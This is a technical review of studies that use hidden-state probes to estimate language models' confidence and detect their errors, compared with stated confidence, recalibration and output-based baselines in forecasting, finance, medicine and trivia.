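Sarfati and colleagues trained the Eternis probes on about 52,000 questions, with one answer per question. They tried every combination of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven stopping points in the text, 756 in all, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that uses the text up to the end of the reasoning. They appear to have made this choice using the test results, so the probe's scores may be slightly too good. The main test set has 302 questions with ten answers each.

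| Model and questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Eternis 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | not given | not given |
| Eternis 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | not given | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

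On the main test, the model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe's readings were close to the actual frequencies over the whole range. With only 302 different questions, even a perfectly calibrated probe would probably show an ECE of a few hundredths, so the probe's ECE of 0.044 leaves little room for improvement.

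Hidden states don't guarantee this result. The attention probes ranked the Eternis model's answers well but were consistently overconfident.

The Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions differ from the training data in theme and format. The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on both, but its average error on the Al Jazeera questions was 14 percentage points, too large to use its probabilities without adjustment. Stated confidence ranked those forecasts only slightly better than chance.

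The two GLM models are open models without this training in forecasting. The researchers used validation questions to choose the layer and type of probe for each. The probes beat stated confidence on ranking for these models as well. But the written reasoning that the probe reads sometimes already contains a draft answer or a stated probability. When the researchers left out such answers, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the 95% confidence interval included zero.

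### The case for recalibrating stated confidence

The probe learned from thousands of graded forecasts how often the model is right, so anyone comparing it with the model's stated confidence should first use the same kind of data to recalibrate that confidence. This could make a large difference for the Eternis model, because its stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did but was too high. Mapping 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove the worst of the overconfidence.

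A Platt curve fitted through those two points, using log-odds, would lower a stated 0.3 to about 0.16, although stated confidences that low were already nearly right. Isotonic regression could lower the high values without changing the low ones.

Sarfati and colleagues tested recalibrated stated confidence on competition mathematics, but not on forecasts. They used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After isotonic regression, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

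Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They applied Platt scaling to several confidence signals, including a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B, using a mix of non-forecasting questions.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
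| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |

Before recalibration, the probe clearly beat stated confidence on both ECE and Brier score. Afterwards, it had the worst ECE of the three, and its Brier score lead over stated confidence had shrunk from 0.037 to 0.014. The remaining lead was small, but better scaling of the stated number had not removed it.

Recalibration also needs far fewer labels than the forecasting probe used. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted Platt scaling to 200 marked questions per task. This lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 21 of 22 combinations of model and task. But the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so for many of these small models, recalibrated confidence matched accuracy on average but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

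Larger models can also rank claims well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that biological hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Platt scaling corrected most of the miscalibration.

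The correction has to be based on the forecaster's own record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts improved when Platt scaling pushed them towards 0 and 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a similar adjustment of fixed strength, which multiplies the log-odds by √3 and so turns 80% into about 92%. This worsened the Brier score slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. The Eternis model's high forecasts need to be lowered instead. Even one model may need different corrections for different types of question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident about questions from a prediction market and underconfident about those from an economic database.

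Dai and colleagues offer a stronger comparator than any of these. They trained a small language model on both outcomes and human forecasts to correct a forecast using only the question and the stated probability. It generally did better than Platt scaling. It doesn't need the forecaster's hidden states, so it would work with a closed model. A probe that didn't outperform it would have little practical advantage.

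For the Eternis model, the difference in ECE is weak evidence that the hidden states contain a better estimate than the text. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, because recalibration could not remove the difference in ranking.

### Removing and adding articles

Sarfati and colleagues next tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals which evidence affected its forecast. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three answers. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the variation between answers to the same prompt.

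The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.215. A lawyer who read the reasoning to find out which documents mattered could easily be misled.

Some of the 107 cases may be noise. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points between repeated answers, two averages of three answers each would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time, the same share the researchers observed. They aimed to show that the changes exceeded ordinary sampling variation but report no figure for this. Word overlap is also a crude measure of reasoning, since replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but hardly changes the text.

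A second test added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, adopted it without mentioning it in 2.5%, and mentioned but resisted it in 14.7%. The influence of the false evidence therefore appeared in the model's reasoning much more often than the influence of real articles did, but mentioning the false evidence usually did not stop the model from adopting it.

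An attention probe at layer 20 tracked the changes in stated probability better than the reasoning did. The calibration test had used a different probe, the covariance probe. Over all 1,792 removals and additions, the rank correlation between the size of the change in the attention probe's output and the change in stated probability was 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

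The two correlations are not directly comparable, because 0.565 includes the added articles and 0.215 does not. The probe had also learned to output a probability, while the measure of reasoning only counted changes in wording. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained to predict correctness from the prompt and the reasoning. Failing to mention an influential article isn't necessarily a lie, although the researchers call the probe a "lie detector".

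### Does the probe read a belief that responds to evidence?

A belief should change when the evidence changes, in addition to meeting the four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In these experiments the probe reading does change, but there are simpler explanations than a belief. The probe reads the prompt as well as the reasoning, so removing an article changes its input directly, and the reading could change even if the model did not use the article.

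The tests also compare the probe with the model's stated probability, and both could respond badly. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence should change the odds of an event as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the event happens / chance of the evidence if it does not)

Suppose a scan result is twice as common in patients who later relapse as in those who don't. A forecaster who gave relapse a 50% chance should move to 67% on seeing it. If the stated probability and the probe reading both rose to 90%, they would agree, but the odds would have risen ninefold instead of doubling.

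Igoe and colleagues showed models experimental results one at a time and measured how far the models' stated probabilities shifted, in log-odds, after each one. On average, the models shifted in the right direction for both supporting and opposing results, but by more than the results justified. Researchers could run the same test on a probe.

Testing how a forecast responds to evidence requires a probe for the probability of the event itself. Sarfati and colleagues' probe estimates whether the model's answer is right, and that answer may change when an article is removed. If the model switched from one court to another with 60% confidence in each, the stated probability and the probe reading could both stay the same even though the forecast had changed. A better test would fix the event, for example "the patient relapses within a year", and remove relevant and irrelevant evidence in turn.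 The reading should move in proportion to the relevance of the evidence removed, and steering the model to change the reading should also change its forecast.

### How much was fixed before reasoning

The researchers tested how much the written reasoning contributes by giving a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which made it answer at once. They compared the results with ten ordinary answers per question.

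The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer for 67% of the questions on the main test, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of Al Jazeera questions. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and produced the same wrong answer in 72%.

Stated confidence changed even less. On the main test, the rank correlation across questions between confidence with reasoning and confidence without it was 0.90. Since the answer changed for a third of the questions, the model's confidence may depend more on how hard a question looks than on the particular answer. The smaller model's probes also suggest this, because they already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

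This early signal doesn't require a probe. The token probabilities of the immediate answer show how widely the model's candidate answers are spread, which the researchers measured as

H = −sum over candidate answers of p × ln(p)

H is zero when one answer has all the probability. In the third of questions with the lowest H, the model was right about 56% of the time after reasoning, compared with 13% in the highest third. The researchers used this and similar measures to decide when to skip the reasoning, which cut the generated text by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. They suggest retrieving more evidence for questions with a high H but did not test this. For a prognosis, that might mean ordering another scan before asking the model to reason further.

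## Whether hidden states add to what the output already shows

Most probe studies compare hidden states with one other signal at a time, such as stated confidence. But a company running a medical or legal assistant could combine several signals, so it needs to know how much a probe would add to them. In one 2026 study, hidden states only slightly improved a strong combination of output signals. In another from the same year, a probe was clearly better than a combination of output signals at finding wrong answers that the model gives on every attempt. Both results can be right, because such answers may have little effect on an average over all answers.

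### The gain over a combined baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang measured how much hidden states add to what the output already shows. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its code in a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it included a code that does not exist, an error similar to citing an invented case in a legal draft. The other task used multiple-choice questions with four options.

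The researchers sorted what they could observe without hidden states into five groups:

- the code or letter the model gave
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples and, in the recall task, stated confidence
- the prompt

A logistic regression on each group produced one error score per answer, and another logistic regression combined the five scores. Statisticians call this two-level method stacking. The researchers then trained a linear probe on one layer, added its score as a sixth input and refitted the final regression. The gain from hidden states is

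gain = AUROC(five output scores and probe score) − AUROC(five output scores)

To train the final regression, the researchers scored each answer with regressions fitted to other answers. Otherwise the final regression would give too much weight to the probe, which overfits its training data.

| Model and task | Output signals | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
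| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probe alone did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but it added far less to the output signals on recall. One reason is that the output signals left little room for improvement. For Qwen, even perfect detection would have added only 0.011. The other reason is that the probe overlaps with the output signals, and it adds nothing by finding errors they already rank as likely. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised the probe's own AUROC on recall from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding it rose only to 0.0043.

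The recall result may not apply to other open-ended answers. The same codes appeared in many answers, so the output baseline could learn which ones were invented. In another test on Qwen, the researchers divided the codes into five groups and tested on each group after training on the others. The AUROC of the output signals fell to 0.809, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.029. The researchers also labelled the answers differently in this test, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, 0.029 is probably the better estimate of the gain for a legal assistant that invents a new case each time.

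The gain also depends on what goes into the baseline. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and adding the full explanations to the baseline reduced its gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Leaving out token probabilities and repeated samples raised Qwen's gain from 0.029 to 0.257, but only because the baseline fell to 0.568. The combined detector got worse, dropping from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compared its probe only with the text of the questions and answers could report a gain of this size and greatly overstate what the probe adds.

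Other studies also found that hidden states added little or no value. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to read the start of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles. The probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included the agreement among several finished answers. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding hidden states to other features lowered AUROC from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793. Adding hidden states also worsened Tayebi Arasteh's text baseline for evidence grades.

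Li and colleagues planned to measure the gain separately at different levels of confidence, but a numerical fault in the token probabilities made that analysis unusable. The probe could therefore be much more useful for some group of answers than their averages show.

### Errors that the model repeats

Wang (2026) examined such a group in *Confidently Wrong*. Three open models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark that requires calculations from company filings. For each wrong answer and a random sample of the right ones, Wang had the model answer the question eight more times. An answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model.

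The output signals were P(True), which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and three summaries of the token probabilities. Wang trained a classifier to combine these signals, using the same labels as for the probe. The AUROCs below cover only unanimous answers, so agreement among samples is the same for every answer and cannot help here.

| Model | Unanimous and wrong, share of all answers | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
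|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.16 higher than that of the combined output signals. The difference was largest for answers with the wrong sign and for calculation errors, where the model found the right figures but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic slip. For calculation errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined signals. The difference was smaller when the model had picked the wrong figures from the filing.

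The difference also matters for deciding which answers a person should check. If reviewers checked the 20% of Llama's answers ranked most doubtful, they would find 11% of the unanimous errors using the combined output signals and 26% using the probe. Checking 20% at random would find 20%. The output signals did worse than chance because they flagged questions on which Llama's answers varied. The probe did only slightly better than chance for Llama, though it found 40% of the unanimous errors for Qwen.

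There are two reasons to be cautious about the probe's lead. First, the combination contained only confidence signals, so a text classifier using the words of the question and answer might match part of the lead. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang applied the same probe to a copy of Qwen with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 over all answers. That copy had learned nothing, so the probe must have relied on surface features of the text. Second, the probe had most of its advantage before the model began to answer, which suggests that it mainly detects questions the model tends to get wrong.

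Second, the probe did not transfer well. When it was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, another set of questions about company accounts, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.16 lower than that of a probe trained on the same dataset it was tested on. This usually left the transferred probe behind the output signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on general science questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on those questions. Even with its own probe, TAT-QA is weak evidence for the probe's lead over the output signals, because each model made only 44 to 74 unanimous errors and two of the three confidence intervals included zero.

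### Why the two results are compatible

Because AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, we can split the probe's overall lead by whether the answers in each pair are unanimous:

overall lead = sum over groups of pairs of (share of all pairs × lead within the group)

About half of Llama's right answers on FinQA were unanimous, but only about 13% of its wrong ones were, so both answers are unanimous in about 7% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe's lead of 0.16 in those pairs contributes only about 0.01 to its overall lead of 0.015. For Qwen, both answers are unanimous in about 57% of pairs, so a lead of 0.12 there contributes about 0.07 to an overall lead of 0.08. An average over all pairs can therefore obscure the probe's advantage on unanimous answers when a model rarely repeats its errors, but not when it often does.

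Li and colleagues added a probe to the output signals, while Wang mainly compared the two. Wang also tested them together, and across all answers, adding the probe raised the AUROC of the combined output signals by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA. These gains are close to those on multiple-choice questions in cybersecurity, although Wang's baseline was weaker because it left out text and repeated samples.

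Results on trivia and science questions support distinguishing repeated errors from other errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined a repeated error as a wrong answer whose meaning stayed the same in 15 further samples. Semantic entropy, which measures how far samples differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors. AUROC can fall below 0.5, the level of chance, because a repeated error looks more certain than many right answers. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. Repeated errors were harder for probes too, but the hidden states still contained a useful signal.

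In the same study, larger models made fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. The comparison covered 2024 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not have continued.

Repeated errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues used this difference by having a second model read the first model's answer and training a probe on the second model's hidden states. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on the hidden states of the larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874. Asking another model the same question, without a probe, might also catch many repeated errors.

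### Repeated errors in medical and legal advice

A patient who doubts a model's medical answer, or a client who doubts a filing deadline it gave, can ask again. If the model repeats its error, the wrong answer becomes more convincing. A service that sends uncertain answers to a doctor or lawyer will also miss a repeated error if it measures uncertainty by agreement among samples.

Taking more samples does not necessarily reveal a model's errors. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studied systems that search documents before answering, as many medical and legal assistants do. In one setting, all 20 samples agreed for 68% of the errors.

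Professionals do not reliably catch convincing errors either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice from a model 92% of the time when no cited source supported it, but only 35% of the time when one did.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) isolated errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same medical question. The main system had Qwen3-8B answer each exam question eight times and searched medical texts only if the answers differed. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed before any search for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder exam, the answers were unanimous for 29% of the questions, and 79% of those were wrong.

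The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again with that evidence in the prompt. Across three exams, the majority answer changed for 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. On MedQA, irrelevant documents changed just 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the content of the evidence mattered. The test is slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question.

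The MedQA study did not test a probe on hidden states, so medicine still has no counterpart to the financial result. A probe would also have to improve on a stronger output-based baseline than in finance. Among the unanimous MedQA answers, the average token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.680. Combining it with the search for counter-evidence and a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another raised the AUROC to 0.730.

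There appears to be no comparable study in law. A legal study would need questions with settled answers, such as when a filing is due or whether a cited case supports a given point.

### Which reasoning failures a probe misses

Errors also differ in how the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, restarted the model from various points in it, and counted how often it then reached the right answer. This let them separate three situations:

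- The model almost never succeeded, even from the beginning.
- The model could still succeed at first, but after a certain step it almost never did.
- The model could still succeed from the last point they tested.

They also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe was well calibrated overall, but for the larger model it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 80% of the wrong answers in the first situation, 81% in the second and 47% in the third. So it was most likely to miss an error when the model had little chance of recovering. If the same holds for legal reasoning, a probe might give a high score to an argument that applies the wrong statute early on and then moves smoothly to a wrong conclusion.

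Another probe trained on the same layers reversed this pattern, so the pattern is not a fixed property of the hidden states. For wrong answers, this probe's training target was the share of restarts that succeeded. It gave lower scores to reasoning that had passed the point of recovery than to reasoning that could still succeed. The probes also differed in design, so the change of target may not be the only cause of the reversal. Anyone who uses a probe should still check which errors it misses, because good overall calibration can hide them.

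Simple baselines did about as well in this study too. For the larger model, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work. The researchers also trained a probe on the smaller model to find the step after which recovery became unlikely. Its prediction was within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

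### Baselines for a probe study

Length is a strong predictor of error in other tasks as well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate error detectors. For models that interpret chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for response length alone. Adding confidence and question type raised it only to 0.858.

The wording of a benchmark can also reveal its labels. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six collections of right and wrong answers, four of which put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. A score based only on the similarity between the two texts had an AUROC of 0.71 on a medical collection and 0.89 on a legal one. A probe with similar results on these collections may have detected only differences in wording.

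Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes another confound, question difficulty. Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the equivalent figure was about 65%, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer.

A probe study should compare its probe with at least the following baselines on the same test questions. It should report AUROC and Brier scores for all answers, for unanimous answers alone, and for a set of questions not used in training.

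1. A constant equal to the average accuracy, and a predictor that uses only the source or subject of the question. Vankadaru and colleagues' pooled medical results show how well the latter can do.
2. The length of the question and of the answer.
3. A text classifier trained on the same labelled answers as the probe. For yes-or-no questions, such as the outcome of an appeal, this should include a classifier that predicts the outcome itself.
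4. Output probability, stated confidence and agreement among samples, each recalibrated on those labelled answers.
5. A trained combination of all these signals, with and without the probe's score, and a confidence interval for the difference.
6. The same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, to measure how much it can learn from the surface of the text.

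## Training a model to state what the probe reads

Showing users a probe's reading, or steering the stated number towards an accuracy reading as Miao and Ungar did, requires access to the model's hidden states for every question. The alternative is to use the probe only in training, so the model learns to state a similar number itself.

Training a model to state what the probe reads made its stated confidence much better calibrated on trivia questions, even for question sets absent from training. But a method without a probe did about as well, and apparently no one has tested whether the probe still works as a check on the model after the training.

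### Overwriting the stated confidence

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with two open models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They first fitted a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer is correct. The probe reads the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is complete.

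They then had each model answer each of 15,000 training questions 20 times, applied the probe to every response, and replaced the stated confidence with the probe's reading. For example, Qwen named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's reading was 0.665, so the edited response still answers York but gives a confidence of 66, both in the reasoning and at the end.

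A confidence of 35 would contradict a phrase such as "definitely true", so the researchers had another language model check whether the wording fitted the new number. They kept at most one response per question. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 of the edited responses, adjusting its weights to make such responses more likely. They started from the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

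A second version of the method assigns each response the average probe reading over all 20 responses to the question. This suits the probe, which ranks answers to the same question only weakly.

### Calibration before and after training

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The figures for the "other sets" are averages over three collections of factual questions that the researchers did not use in training.

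| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| The same, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Model trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Model trained with ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Model trained on probe readings | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
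| Model trained on average probe readings | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| Probe itself, on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |

The original model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but 26% of those in the other sets, and its stated confidence hardly reflected the difference. Training on probe readings cut calibration error on the other sets by about four fifths. For Ministral, expected calibration error (ECE) on these sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140, and to 0.089 with average readings.

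On TriviaQA, isotonic recalibration did as well as training the model. It did badly on the other sets because it had been fitted to data on which the model was usually right. Xi and colleagues did not try refitting it on a few hundred graded answers from each new set. That would probably have removed much of the calibration error, though it could not have raised the AUROC.

The ConfTuner result makes it doubtful that the probe is essential. *ConfTuner* (2025) introduced this method, which trains a model on its own graded answers to lower the Brier score of its final confidence. On the other sets it had the best AUROC and Brier score of any trained model, although Xi and colleagues ran it only once. Its drawback is that a response can give two different confidences, leaving a lawyer unsure which to use. When a response also mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, the final number differed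 from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe readings.

Training on probe readings also made the confidences more coherent. When a model gives several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. On average they added up to 229% for the original Qwen and 138% for the trained one.

### Why success rates were worse training targets

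The model trained to state the average probe reading had an ECE of 0.113 on the other sets, compared with 0.227 for the model trained to state its success rate on each question. The success rate was the more accurate label, though, and needs no probe. On held-out samples of the training questions, a success rate based on ten answers had a typical error of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe reading.

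To find out why, the researchers built two hybrid sets of labels. The first ranked responses by success rate but took its values from the probe, and ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.233. The second ranked responses by the probe but took its values from the success rates, and ECE fell to 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the probe ranked the responses.

Nearly all the improvement in Brier score from the probe's order came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly. On these, the model trained on success rates stated an average confidence of 29%, and the hybrid 18%. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's reading because it is a simple function of hidden states. Whether a model knows one obscure fact may be less predictable, so training on success rates partly teaches it to memorize individual questions. In line with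 this, the trained models matched the probe's labels more closely than the success rates even on training questions. The researchers tested this explanation only on Qwen.

### Remaining errors

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions from 40 MMLU subjects. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023, and from 0.127 to 0.058 on a harder exam not used in training. The 40 subjects probably include medicine and law, but the study gives no separate results for them.

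The researchers asked each MMLU question with the options in four different orders. When the trained model chose the same wrong answer in all four, it stated an average confidence of 69%, compared with 91% when it chose the right answer in all four. The probe's average for consistent errors was 67%, so the probe provided no better signal for training.

Some confidence in wrong answers is unavoidable even with perfect calibration. For a perfectly calibrated model,

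average confidence in wrong answers = Brier score / share of wrong answers

The trained model had a Brier score of 0.102 and got 15.9% of the questions wrong. If its confidence is calibrated, dividing the first figure by the second gives its average confidence on wrong answers, which is 64%. A patient who receives a wrong answer will usually see a fairly high number next to it, and only better separation of right and wrong answers can lower that number.

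Calibration was also poor where correct answers were rare. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the trained Qwen was right 7.6% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the 0.07 it would have scored by always stating 7.6% confidence.

On competition mathematics, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Its scale came from questions that Qwen got right 73% of the time, while Qwen got 94% of the mathematics right. The trained model's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.053. But that model answered 90% of the problems correctly, so stating 90% every time would also have been well calibrated.

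All these tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters and short answers that a program can grade, unlike a page of medical or legal advice.

### Predicting the later reading from the question

Kale moved a probe's reading to an earlier point instead of having the model state it in the text. Models usually judge an answer better after giving it than before. On mathematics, for example, the AUROC of stated confidence from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.61 before solving and 0.77 afterwards. But a reading after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as one based on the question alone.

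Kale's method, future confidence distillation, trains a probe on hidden states after the answer, then fits a ridge regression that predicts the probe's reading from hidden states before the answer. The table gives average AUROCs for five open models.

| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
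| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

These averages imply that the distilled predictor closed 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between the two probes. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because Kale calculated the share for each model and then averaged the results. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the later probe.

Kale also reports that the method works with only 25 training examples, although the later probe, which supplied the targets, was trained on the full training set, so the method still needed hundreds of marked answers. The predictor did not transfer reliably between subject areas, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

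This method doesn't change what the model says, so the user would still see the original stated confidence.

### Lowering confidence only on likely errors

Both kinds of training above produce a number for every question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, instead tried to change a model's stated confidence only when its answer was probably wrong. They had two 4-billion-parameter models solve mathematics problems and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

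After the model has written its answer, a probe estimates the chance that a "yes" would accompany a wrong answer. The method then rescales the output of attention heads in the next four layers:

new output = (1 + (g − 1)·s) × old output

Here g is a multiplier learned separately for each head, and s is the probe's reading if it is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise. With g = 0.2, a reading of 0.9 shrinks the head's output to 28% of its original size, and a reading of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. Training adjusted the multipliers to make "yes" less likely after wrong answers while largely preserving its probability after right ones.

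The researchers applied the change either at the token just before the "yes" or "no", or at the five tokens before that one. They calculated ECE and AUROC from the probability of "yes", which the user does not see.

| Model and place of change | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
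| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Suppose Qwen outputs "yes" for 1,000 answers, of which 780 are right and 220 are wrong. The change at the last token would switch the output to "no" for 181 of the 220 wrong answers, but also for 84 of the 780 right ones. About 95% of the answers still marked "yes" would be right, up from 78%.

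The study doesn't compare its method with the simplest alternative, which is to print "no" whenever the probe's reading is at least 0.5. That rule needs no change to the attention heads and might work just as well. The study also doesn't show whether the method could lower a percentage by the right amount.

### A preregistered failure and its rescue

Fine-tuning on confidence can also fail completely. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B. The confidence targets came from repeated answers instead of a probe. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

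As planned, training used only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn to imitate wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. The trained model still stated high confidence. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this result ended the experiment.

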